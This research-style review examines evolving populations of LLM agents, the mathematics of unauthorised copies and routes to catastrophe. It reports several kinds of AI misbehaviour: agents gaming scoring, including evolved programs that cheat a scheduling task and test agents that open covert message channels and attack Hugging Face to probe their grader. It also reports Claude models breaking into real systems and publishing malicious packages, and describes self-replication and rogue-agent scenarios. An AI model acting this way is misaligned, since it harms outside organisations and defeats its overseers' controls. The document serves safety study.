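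In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), evolved programs for managing mobile networks also kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. The experiment gave both methods the same number of programs but did not equalise tokens, so a difference in computing power could still explain the result. The size of the budget can also change which method does best. On one task in *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the method that looked worst with one starting run was the best with forty.

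#### An ability the model already had

The founding agent also needs skilled prompting, to bring out any ability that the model already had from training.

If the weights never change, every descendant is the founding model with different text and code around it, so one could argue that the model was always capable of whatever the descendant does. A workable test is whether people can get the founder to do the same thing without the evolved files, using the same number of tokens. If they can't, the population has built something the founder lacked, such as a method or a working program.

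#### Help from people or a newer model

People can supply much of a result without noticing. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. The system's standard prompt includes expert hints, such as placing circles in the corners. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them.

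The way people state a problem can affect the result more than the choice of search method. On one mathematical problem, where lower numbers are better, every search method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem, every method reached 0.3482. A study of agents should therefore record each human contribution, including changes to prompts, rules and software, and repeat the run without it.

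A change of model is easier to control for. Researchers can keep the same model throughout, or run the founder's scaffold on the new model. Zhang and colleagues ran the second kind of test with the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the best evolved scaffold still scored far higher than the founder's.

#### Learning, luck and cheating

Agents can improve by learning from experience even if selection contributes nothing. Researchers can isolate the effect of selection by choosing at random which agents become parents, while letting the agents work, learn and copy themselves as usual.

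Gideoni and colleagues did something close to this. One of their simple methods showed the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. On the same $20 budget, this method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. Independent attempts matched or beat it on four. Seeing earlier programs seemed to help the model somewhat, but choosing the best ones added little. The comparison is rough because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

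Selection can also favour agents that scored well by luck, so the selected agents need to be tested on new problems. Gideoni and colleagues found that automatically designed scaffolds for competition mathematics scored well on the problems used to select them, but did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote among several answers.

The evidence also needs a check for cheating. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, a program had to schedule 300 transactions. The best evolved program scored five times as high as the independent attempts by scheduling only three. When the researchers required all 300, evolution's lead fell to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same trick, because selection had spread it.

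#### Interaction and descent

Researchers can test whether interaction matters by switching off messages and shared files while keeping everything else the same. Weng and colleagues did this when they compared agents that shared their discoveries with agents that did not.

Tracing agents' lineages shows when an ability appeared, what it was built from and whether agents with it left more successors. Researchers can then reverse a change to see if the ability disappears, as Lenski and colleagues did with digital organisms in Avida.

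Finally, researchers should test individual descendants away from the group. If a descendant still has the ability, its own files are enough to produce it. If not, the ability may depend on the group, in which case a group of descendants should outperform an equally large group of founders given the same number of tokens.

### Formal measures of continuing evolution

#### Evolutionary activity

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, looked for a way to tell whether an observed system is evolving. They reasoned that useful innovations tend to last. In the version that Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) set out in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, every component, such as a genotype, has a counter that rises by one for each time step in which the component exists. They calculate three figures from the counters:

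- **Diversity**, D, is the number of components present.
- **Mean activity** is the sum of all the counters divided by D.
- **New activity** is the sum of the counters that have only recently passed the level that suggests usefulness, divided by D.

A neutral comparison run, or "shadow", measures how long components last by chance. It has the same mutation rate as the real run and the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but which individuals reproduce or die is random. A component that lasts much longer in the real run than is typical in the shadow has probably been useful.

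Bedau and colleagues applied the measure to the fossil record and to Echo, a simulation in which creatures fight, trade and mate. Echo produced useful innovations under some settings, but its diversity stayed within limits. At very high mutation rates, Echo looked just like its shadow, because almost every offspring differed from its parent and no useful genotype could last. In the fossil record, innovations kept appearing and diversity kept growing.

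Agents built on language models could produce the same false negative because they often reword their notes. If every wording counts as a separate component, a useful method would seem to disappear when an agent rewrote it, even if the meaning stayed the same. Echo's shadow creatures only reproduce and die, but shadow agents would also need to work and edit their notes. Otherwise, the measure would count improvements that came from learning as effects of selection.

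Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a component. If they count only individual agents, they might overlook a team that has begun to copy itself as a unit, although Bedau and colleagues expect that such a change would often leave traces in the counts of individual agents.

#### MODES

In 2019 Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, proposed a set of measures that does not need a shadow run. They count a component only if it still has descendants a fixed number of generations later. They then measure four things:

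| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Change | Surviving components that were absent at the previous check |
| Novelty | Surviving components that have never appeared at any earlier check |
| Complexity | The most parts in any surviving component whose removal would lower its fitness |
| Ecology | The variety of surviving components and how evenly the population is divided among them |

In Avida, complexity kept rising when programs earned rewards for logic problems. Without those rewards, it rose quickly, fell and then levelled off. Novelty gradually declined.

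Dolson and colleagues also tested a much simpler model, in which novelty reliably continued to the end only when the mutation rate was high. Some of that novelty was drift, because some lineages survived by luck for long enough to pass the filter. Agents' reworded notes could pass the same way, so MODES might measure constant novelty in a population that had learned nothing.

A longer filter removes more drift but takes more time. Without selection, a population of N typically needs about 2N generations before all its members descend from one ancestor. That would take about two to three years for 100 agents on home devices at the speeds estimated earlier, though selection would shorten it.

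The complexity measure can also undercount the useful lines in a language model agent's notes. Deleting a useful line may do no harm if training gave the model the same information or another line repeats it, so the measure would not count that line.

Hu and Rong describe the split between Spore.fun's Adam and Eve as a spike in evolutionary activity that also passes the MODES filter. They did not calculate either measure and had no neutral run for comparison, so the claim is only an analogy.

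#### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. The paper illustrates these conditions with television sets. A set that shows random noise soon stops being novel, because the observer learns the overall pattern and has nothing left to learn. A set that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

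Evidence of an evolved, unplanned capability depends on what the observer already knows and how long they watch. Human experts found strategies in the Go-playing program AlphaGo that were new to them and that they could learn from, but an observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new. AdA, an agent trained on billions of possible game tasks, kept gaining skills for about a month before its progress began to level off.

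People can easily mistake a language model's existing abilities for new ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data is not open-ended, because an observer could in principle learn everything it can produce. It can still seem open-ended to people because they can't remember that much. A population of agents that slowly revealed its model's existing abilities would look inventive for the same reason. A second AI model that had studied a very large sample of the founder's work would be better at judging whether an ability was new.

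For safety purposes, the observer should predict which tasks the agents can complete, because a population that kept inventing new styles of poetry could meet both conditions without becoming more capable. Even then, a system that produces fewer and fewer new ideas can meet the definition, since prediction errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on keep rising but never reach 1.

All of these measures describe a pattern, not its cause. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* similarly notes that classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became so. Researchers would still need the comparison groups to show that evolution produced an ability.

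### What theory can establish

Theory can show what follows if certain conditions hold. For example, Sheth and colleagues prove from the definition of novelty alone that open-ended systems are unpredictable, but their proof does not show that any population of agents is open-ended. Similarly, Harris's theorem about rising fitness does not identify the abilities that the fittest agents would have.

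Theory can also rule out some explanations, such as selection among agents that inherit nothing, and help plan experiments by estimating how long a useful change takes to spread. Researchers have to measure whether real agents inherit changes faithfully enough, or learn more good habits than bad ones.

An experiment can show only that new abilities kept appearing for as long as it ran. Neither theory nor experiment can show that a real population will keep developing them forever.

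### A model experiment

The following design would test whether selection among agents can produce an ability that nobody planned. All agents run on one open-weight model with fixed weights, inside a sealed network. They earn processor time by doing ordinary programming jobs for simulated customers, and can edit their notes, tools and scaffolds. Each of four groups has 20 separate populations:

| Group | Who leaves copies | Can agents share messages and files? |
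|---|---|---|
| Full | Agents that earn more processor time leave more copies | Yes |
| Random parents | Chance decides | Yes |
| No contact | Agents that earn more processor time leave more copies | No |
| Founder only | Nobody, since every attempt starts from the original files | No |

The first three groups have 50 agents per population and run for 40 generations, with 100,000 tokens per agent in each generation. That makes 200 million tokens per population. Each population in the founder-only group gets the same total, split into 2,000 separate attempts. All 80 populations together would use 16 billion tokens, about five and a half times as many as the runs in Oved and colleagues' main comparison.

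Forty generations should be enough for several changes to spread one after another. A variant that leaves twice as many successors as the rest needs about six generations to grow from one agent in 50 to half the population.

Before the experiment starts, an independent team prepares 40 tasks unrelated to the paid jobs. The team does its best to get the founder to complete them, and replaces any task the founder completes even once in 1,000 attempts. If the founder fails a task every time, its success rate on that task is probably below 0.3%. A fixed list could miss the most surprising abilities, so at the end reviewers read the agents' logs, without knowing which group each log came from, and write more tasks. The founder gets 1,000 attempts at each of these as well.

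The researchers then take the highest earner from each population and test it alone, with 20 attempts at a new version of each task. A population succeeds if its agent completes any one task at least five times. They repeat the test with teams of ten descendants and teams of ten founders to look for abilities that only a group has.

If at least 12 of the 20 full populations succeeded, compared with at most three in each other group, this would be strong evidence that selection and interaction together produced the abilities, provided that the lineages fit this explanation. A gap this large would arise by chance in less than one in a hundred experiments if two groups had the same success rate. The lineages should show that the changes behind each ability spread because their carriers left more copies, and deleting those changes should remove the ability.

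Other results would point elsewhere:

- If the founder-only group did as well as the full group, repeated attempts would be enough to explain the abilities.
- If the group with random parents did as well, the explanation would be learning and sharing, not selection.
- If the group without contact did as well, but the other two did not, selection would still get the credit and interaction would not.
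- If no population succeeded, that would count against the idea at this scale. But 20 failures out of 20 are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

### How existing studies compare

No study in the table below meets all the tests. Avida comes closest, but its researchers deliberately rewarded the ability that evolved. For AI agents, the most important missing evidence is a comparison with the founder given equal computing power. The Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents made several attempts at a task and chose the best, so extra computing power may explain part of their improvement. Moltbook and Spore.fun also fail the test for human help, because people steered many of Moltbook's agents and repaired Spore.fun's.

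"Partly" means a study ran a similar but weaker test. Some studies had other aims, so a missing test is not necessarily a flaw.

| Study | Founder with equal computing power | Interaction switched off | Random parents | Traced lineage | Tested away from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avida (Lenski and colleagues) | Passed, since a fixed program gains nothing by running longer | Never ran | Partly: no population succeeded without rewards for simpler steps | Passed | Passed |
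| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | Never ran | Does not apply | Partly: always using the latest version as parent worked less well | Passed | Passed |
| Group-Evolving Agents (Weng and colleagues) | Never ran | Passed, with equal numbers of agents | Never ran | Passed | Passed |
| Digital Red Queen (Kumar and colleagues) | Partly: 8 attempts against 1,000 steps | Partly: programs evolved against one fixed opponent stayed specialised | Never ran | Never ran | Passed, against unfamiliar opponents |
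| Naming game (Flint Ashery and colleagues) | Failed: one agent shows the bias if given the right history | Passed: the bias is absent without a history | No reproduction | No reproduction | Does not apply |
| Search for security flaws (Anthropic) | Failed: similar tokens per flaw in the code that both methods searched | Partly: the group found different flaws but used more tokens | No reproduction | No reproduction | Never ran |
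| Moltbook (several studies) | Never ran | Never ran | No reproduction | No reproduction | Partly: one rewritten file made agents somewhat harder to trick |
| Spore.fun (Hu and Rong) | Never ran | Never ran | Never ran | Partly: the family tree is known, but nobody traced an ability through it | Never ran |

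## Why safe individual agents can form an unsafe population

Cadotte uses standard population mathematics to show that an agent's unauthorised copies can form a large population even if a safety test shows that they disappear faster than they multiply. The population can still grow if new copies keep arriving, if different lineages help each other, or if the conditions for copying keep changing.

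### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of successors each agent in a lineage leaves. Epidemiologists use the same measure for the number of people each patient infects. If R is 0.5, a single agent has an average of 0.5ᵗ descendants in generation t, which is about 0.001 by the tenth generation. The chance that any descendants remain cannot be higher than this average, so it is at most one in a thousand.

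The lineage averages 1/(1 − R) agents over its whole life, including the first. That is two agents if R is 0.5, but 100 if R is 0.99, so a lineage close to the threshold can become large before it dies out. If R is above one, the average grows without limit, although many lineages still die out by chance.

R depends on how many chances an agent gets to pass on an idea or copy itself. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, gives the rule of thumb that an idea tends to spread once each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that the agent passes it on at each meeting. The same arithmetic applies to copying. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself to its first target in 19% of runs, so its R would exceed one if each copy could try six such targets before someone removed it. At the 6% success rate for the third target, each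 copy would need to try 17.

R also depends on how quickly people remove agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) projected an R of 21 to 32 for an attack that spreads between agents, assuming owners clean up 5% of infected agents in each cycle. If they cleaned up half, the same formula would give about 1.6 to 2.4.

### A steady supply of strays

Suppose a company runs 1,000 permitted agents, and their number grows by 10% per generation. In each generation, one in a thousand produces a stray, meaning a copy outside the permitted system. Each stray leaves 0.5 successors, so every stray lineage dies out. If H is the number of permitted agents and U the number of strays, then

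Hₜ₊₁ = 1.1Hₜ

Uₜ₊₁ = 0.5Uₜ + 0.001Hₜ

With no strays at the start, the solution is Uₜ = (1.1ᵗ − 0.5ᵗ)/0.6.

| Generation | Permitted agents | Strays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,594 | 4 |
| 50 | 117,391 | 196 |
| 100 | 13.8 million | 23,000 |

New lineages start faster than old ones disappear, and in the long run there is one stray for every 600 permitted agents. Removing strays faster has a limited effect. Even if no stray left successors, there would be about 12,500 at generation 100, because the permitted agents would produce that many in one generation. Cutting the rate at which permitted agents produce strays to one in ten thousand would reduce the total to about 2,300.

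The permitted population does not have to grow. At the same rate, a constant population of ten million agents would produce 10,000 new strays per generation, and the total number of strays would settle at about 20,000.

Mathematicians call this a branching process with immigration, and ecologists call the permitted agents a source and the strays a sink. Cadotte notes that Anthropic's stated objective is to keep unauthorised replication below the threshold at which it sustains itself. The strays in this example always stay below that threshold.

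Even lineages that are bound to die out can produce a variant that sustains itself. About 250,000 strays in total would exist over the 100 generations. If one in 100,000 (an invented figure) had a heritable change that raised its R above one, two or three self-sustaining lineages would probably start. Cadotte cites a 2003 model by Antia and co-authors in which a disease that spreads poorly among people keeps arriving from an outside source until one of its variants adapts. In that model, raising the disease's R could make an adapted variant more likely even while R stayed below one.

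### Lineages that help each other

Suppose lineages A and B each have an R of 0.5 on their own, but each member also adds 0.6 members to the other lineage. If both start with 100 agents, the next generation of A has 50 from its own members and 60 from B's, or 110 in total. The same is true of B, so both grow by 10% per generation:

Aₜ₊₁ = 0.5Aₜ + 0.6Bₜ

Bₜ₊₁ = 0.6Aₜ + 0.5Bₜ

The four coefficients form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue, here 1.1, gives the long-run growth per generation. Cadotte suggests that one lineage might supply login credentials that the other needs for copying, while the other supplies computing power or storage.

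This simple version has a weakness. Members of A add members to B even when B has none to help, so each agent really has 1.1 successors. A tester who counted both kinds would see the growth. Cadotte therefore also studies a stricter version, in which agents produce only their own kind and the benefit of a partner levels off. A lineage whose partner has abundance x multiplies each generation by

m(x) = 0.75 + 0.75x/(1 + x)

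Alone, each lineage shrinks by a quarter per generation. It grows only when x is above 0.5.

Cadotte simulated this with individual agents, counting 256 agents as one unit of x. Each lineage started with 256 agents, and each condition had 32 runs of 12 generations. Lineages on their own fell to an average of about eight agents. They did about as badly when the two lineages were together but could not help each other. When they could help each other, both grew in every run, to an average of about 5,000 agents each.

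Total population size can be a misleading guide to whether a population will grow. In a version of the model without randomness, a population with 256 agents of one lineage and 64 of the other shrank for seven generations, then grew more than 250,000-fold by generation 60. A larger starting population, with 512 and 26 agents, almost vanished because the smaller lineage was too rare to keep the other one going.

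#### A critical size

A single population can have a similar threshold. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled N agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κN agents, while the population loses μN agents over the same period, so it grows if κp(N) is greater than μ. They assume that the chance of success rises with the size of the group:

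p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁₆)(N/16)^(−β)

Here p₁₆ is the success rate of a group of 16, and β measures how much extra members help. In the example, p₁₆ is 10%, β is 0.035 and growth requires a success rate of 20%. A group of 16 therefore declines, while a group of more than about 463 grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

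The threshold is very sensitive to β. Halving β raises the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling β lowers it to about 86. But β is hard to measure, because increasing the group from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12%. Telling those rates apart reliably would take thousands of attempts at each group size.

The model also assumes that one success brings in enough resources for every member to add successors. If a break-in yielded ten machines regardless of group size, losses would eventually catch up with gains. Larger populations might also be easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that scarcity and detection could change the result, and they do not establish whether any current population is near a threshold. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system had about 10,000 agents, but the company's published data on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of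 up to 16 agents.

### Rules that change

The third example has two types of agent, A and B, and two rules for how they reproduce. Under rule 1, each A makes two Bs, and Bs do not reproduce. Under rule 2, each B makes two As, and As do not reproduce. Each agent lasts one generation.

| Generation | Rule 1 only | Rule 2 only | Alternating, rule 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 A | 1 A | 1 A |
| 1 | 2 B | None | 2 B |
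| 2 | None | None | 4 A |
| 3 | None | None | 8 B |
| 4 | None | None | 16 A |

For example, type A might run on office computers and be able to reach only home computers, in the evening, while type B goes from home computers back to office computers in the morning. Cadotte mentions more ordinary changes, such as updating defences or moving work between platforms. The mathematics of switched systems deals with processes like this, whose rules change over time.

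The effect also occurs in a less extreme version of this example. Cadotte lets every type leave an average of 0.1 successors of each type under both rules, except where the original rule gives two. In the long run, each rule alone shrinks the population by about 45% per generation, but alternating them still doubles it each generation. Growth depends on the order in which the rules apply. Of the 256 possible schedules of eight generations, 58 produce growth if repeated. If each rule always stays in force for at least two generations, the population dies out.

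A stronger defence can therefore make matters worse. Two rules that each shrink every type by 10% per generation are safe in any order. The two rules above make the population shrink faster when either is used alone, but grow when they alternate.

Testers could detect this problem by measuring one generation at a time, since type A leaves two successors under rule 1. They would miss it if they judged each rule only by whether the population eventually died out.

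### When a guarantee is possible

Cadotte also proves an upper limit on the average number of strays that permitted agents will ever produce. The proof gives each type of permitted agent a fixed weight and adds up the weights. It needs three conditions:

- Under every rule that could apply, reproduction multiplies the expected weighted total by at most q, which is below one.
- The agents that people add from outside have a finite weighted total, S, over all time.
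- The expected number of new strays per generation is at most ℓ times the weighted total.

If the starting total is W₀, the expected number of strays is then at most ℓ(W₀ + S)/(1 − q). For a population of 1,000 agents, each of weight one, that shrinks by 10% per generation, with no additions and one stray per thousand agents, the expected number is at most 10. The permitted population in the earlier example, which grew by 10% per generation, would produce about 138,000 strays in 100 generations, not counting the strays' own successors.

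The alternating rules fail the first condition. Rule 1 turns one A into two Bs, so an A would have to weigh more than two Bs. Under rule 2, a B would have to weigh more than two As, and no weights can satisfy both requirements.

The conditions must also hold for rules that descendants could inherit. In one of Cadotte's examples, the original copying rule and the only variant one change away both prevent strays, but a variant two changes away allows them. The third condition can also fail if selection makes riskier variants more common.

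Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers all future time only if the permitted population shrinks towards zero. If a company keeps 1,000 agents running, the same reasoning can limit strays only over a fixed period, in this example to an average of 100 over 100 generations. The limit also applies only to the average, so if the expected number of strays is 10, there could still be up to a 10% chance of 100 or more.

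Cadotte extends the result to harm by multiplying together the number of chances to produce a stray, the probability of a stray, and the most harm each stray could add. Someone would have to establish that last figure separately. Permitted agents can also harm people without producing any strays.

### What researchers would have to measure

Cadotte points out that current AI systems generally have only some of the features the framework assumes, and that checking its conditions for real agents at scale is an unsolved problem.

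| Quantity | Evidence so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Successors per stray | Success rates on easy laboratory targets | How many real targets a stray would find, and how long it would last |
| Strays per permitted agent | Unprompted copying in some test situations | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Help between lineages | Simulations with invented values | Whether real lineages would help each other copy |
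| Benefit of larger groups | OpenAI's cybersecurity data for up to 16 agents | Whether the benefit continues with thousands |
| Changing conditions | Calculations for a few simple rules | Which conditions real agents would meet, and in what order |

Existing replication tests measure only part of what determines R. *SOCK* (2025), a proposed benchmark for self-replication, notes that these tests often leave out persistence and limits on computing power and money. Palisade's tests also gave each agent only one target, so no agent could produce more than one successor.

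R has to be estimated from the early stage of growth, because an average over a lineage's whole history can be misleadingly low even when the records are complete. If one agent starts a lineage that makes 20 copies and then runs out of machines, the 21 agents have left an average of just under one successor each, although the lineage spread to every machine it could reach. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R separately for early and later stages as content spread between agents, and found that it fell below one as uninfected agents ran out.

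The spread was also uneven. Among agents infected early enough to pass the content on, 43% infected no others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the infections. A small sample could miss the few agents that cause most of the infections and make R look lower than it is.

Researchers can test whether a population sustains itself by spreading or depends on a steady supply by removing the original source and seeing whether the population persists. *EVOMAL* (2026) did this with harmful skills in a library that coding agents add to and reuse. According to its analysis, five rounds can be too few to tell whether the harmful skills will die out or take over.

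## How such populations could cause a catastrophe

A self-sustaining population could cause a catastrophe only if its agents damaged something that very many people depend on, and people failed to stop them or repair the damage in time. The evidence on whether this could happen comes from forecasts, scenarios and accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most informative accidents, in which agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

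### How a population could start

The easiest way to start a population is on purpose. Anyone can download an open-weight model, connect it to a scaffold and tell it to spread. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*, expects most uncontrolled agents to begin with a person who gives them some cryptocurrency and tells them to earn more. In the scenario, about 100,000 agents are running beyond anyone's control by November 2026:

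| Main aim | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% |
| Cyberwarfare, with a state's backing at the start | 20% |
| Miscellaneous, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% |
| Destruction | 3% |

The shares are guesses, but there is a reason for putting money first, since agents that pursue only money can pay for more copies.

Thieves could also start a population with a more capable model by stealing its weights. In the scenario, a government runs a frontier model on rented computers, and someone at the cloud company copies the weights and sells them. In a milder breach in April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited test of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group could use the model but did not have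 its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

A population could also start by accident. Someone might give an agent money and permission to start copies of itself, then lose track of it. A researcher might release a worm on a test network that turns out to have an internet connection. Agents might also break out of a test environment themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that this won't happen.

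### The 2026 test-environment incidents

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents without the usual safeguards, but meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages in a service that supplied software packages.

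*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

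The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. They had already worked out the answers, but they believed the program would check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines.

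The agents behaved like a population in some ways. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores but would help the others. What they learned also passed to later agents that were not copies of them. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different OpenAI model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

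But the agents did not start their own successors. OpenAI launched all of them on its own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not describe any agent installing a copy of its model elsewhere. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those of every main coordinator Wijk and colleagues identified in the attack. OpenAI stopped the remaining tests after an alert on 19 July and later locked away the weights of the model most responsible.

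#### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

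In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Mythos 5 had considered that the site might be real, but convinced itself that it was not. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it realised the company was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real, but continued.

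Anthropic reports that no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* concludes that the models in both companies' incidents were focused on their assigned tests and had no independent goals. For a population to start in this way, an agent would also have to set up a copy outside the company, though not necessarily with its own weights. In Palisade's tests, agents running on closed models installed an open-weight model instead, but only because researchers had told them to spread.

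### Malware that disables infrastructure

A worm that adapts its attacks could cause a disaster in four steps. It would have to get into ordinary computers, spread through networks with different defences, reach the systems that run essential services such as power or water, and disable them for longer than people could cope without them. Guan and colleagues' worm completed much of the first two steps in a laboratory.

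The third step is probably the weakest. Operators can separate control systems from office networks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that dividing networks, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and fixing flaws would still block such a worm. But a worm that had spread widely enough might keep running after its author's servers were gone.

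The *Rogue Replication Timeline* predicts that most attacks on infrastructure will fail, because its agents are only about as good at hacking as human professionals. It predicts that some will succeed against targets that criminals usually leave alone, such as disaster relief, and that the effects will be worst in poorer countries. The scenario may underestimate the attackers, since OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws within days. However, being able to break into a software company does not mean an agent could keep a region's power off for weeks.

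A population could also disrupt services without trying to. In early July, OpenAI's agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working. A worm that overloaded hospital computers while it searched for processors could do serious harm even if its only aim was to spread.

This route does not depend on evolution, which would matter more afterwards, if surviving variants got better at avoiding the clean-up.

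### Agents that pay for their own computers

A population with money could grow by paying for computers, without having to break into them. Money does no harm by itself, but a larger and richer population could do more damage by the other routes.

To keep running on rented hardware, an agent has to earn more than it spends. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* uses the example of a GPU that costs $1 an hour. Suppose starting a copy costs another $50. An agent that earns $1.10 an hour would need about three weeks to save up for a copy, while one that earns $2 would need about two days. An agent that earns 95 cents would eventually run out of money. A small fall in income, for example from many agents competing for the same work, could therefore cause a growing population to shrink.

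#### METR's analysis of 2024

METR examined this route in a 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, and found no decisive barrier to a large population. It estimated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they gained a 5% share of business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a payment. At $2 an hour per GPU, $300 million would rent about 17,000 GPUs full-time for a year.

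METR thought that agents could still get computing power by buying used gaming GPUs or setting up shell companies, even if sellers refused to deal with customers they could not identify. It also expected the authorities to have trouble shutting down many small, hidden groups of computers.

Some of the inputs to this analysis have changed since then:

| Input | In 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
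| Copying | Mostly a future ability | Agents on open-weight models copy themselves in laboratory tests |
| Income | Fraud looked lucrative enough | Still no good evidence that agents can support themselves without help |
| Computing power | Agents would buy or rent it | Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on captured machines, at no cost to its author |
| Resistance to shutdown | Agents would hide in many places | OpenAI's agents regained access with keys that others had left, but depended on computers that OpenAI controlled |

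The case for a large population is thus stronger on copying and computing power but has changed little on income, which now looks like its weakest part. One small piece of evidence is that Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, which it thought it needed to set up an email address and publish its package, and failed. It then found an email provider that did not ask for a number, but avoiding that cost does not show that it could earn an income. Spore.fun's agents did raise money, but with developers' help and from speculators who knew they were taking part in an experiment.

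Income matters less to a population that runs on stolen computers.

### Competition for energy and computing power

*We might be dropping the ball* argues that once AI systems are independent enough to count as a species, they will compete with people for resources such as energy and space. This competition could cause a catastrophe only if the population became enormous and people could not or would not cut off its supplies.

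This seems a long way off. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario with about a million uncontrolled agents by early 2027. If each kept one data-centre GPU busy, and each GPU used a kilowatt including cooling, they would need a gigawatt, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and about 0.03% of the world's electricity. Even with eight GPUs per agent, the share would be about 0.2%.

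A much larger population of agents would need new chips and power stations, which people would have to build unless machines could do it alone. People might build them willingly if the agents paid. In the scenario, cloud companies oppose strict identity checks because they earn so much from uncontrolled agents. Competition from the agents might then first raise the price of electricity and computing. Shortages would probably not threaten lives unless agents also controlled part of industry.

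### Help for human attackers

Uncontrolled agents might help groups that want to kill large numbers of people. An agent would have to be willing to help, find such a group and give its members knowledge they lacked. The group would then have to carry out the attack.

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, some agents contact terrorists in 2026 but know too little to help much with weapons of mass destruction. In 2027 a terrorist group uses stolen copies of a stronger model to work on a biological weapon. The group still needs months, because laboratory work is slow and its equipment is poor. This physical work is the main obstacle in the scenario, because software alone cannot do it.

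It is also unclear how much a population would add to the danger. A group that could get help from an escaped agent could often download the same model and use it directly. The population would matter more if its agents had money, stolen data or the weights of a model that others could not download, or if they sought out attackers who would not have thought of using AI.

OpenAI warns that people may also use such agents to carry out attacks. It expects attackers with AI to work faster, on a larger scale and with better coordination than attackers without it. This danger exists whether or not the agents escape their owners' control.

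### Dependence on agents that nobody runs

People could also lose control without an attack. Suppose an agent runs a cheap payroll service, and its owner dies or loses interest. The agent keeps paying its own bills, rewrites its software and starts copies to handle new customers. Thousands of small firms come to rely on it. When it starts making decisions that harm them, nobody has the authority to correct it, and switching it off would leave their workers unpaid.

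Ulrich describes three similar scenarios in the journal *AI and Ethics*, involving coding agents that modify themselves, companion chatbots that seek resources, and trading bots organised as legal companies. The software gains computing budgets, emotional influence over users and legal leverage without becoming generally intelligent. Ulrich warns that such software could drain computing resources, trap users in harmful dependence and become embedded in important financial systems.

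Dependence could also make the agents politically harder to remove. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, several hundred thousand uncontrolled agents and a few million people campaign for AI rights, and some countries welcome the agents as extra workers. Governments that tried to remove the agents would then face opposition from voters as well as from the agents.

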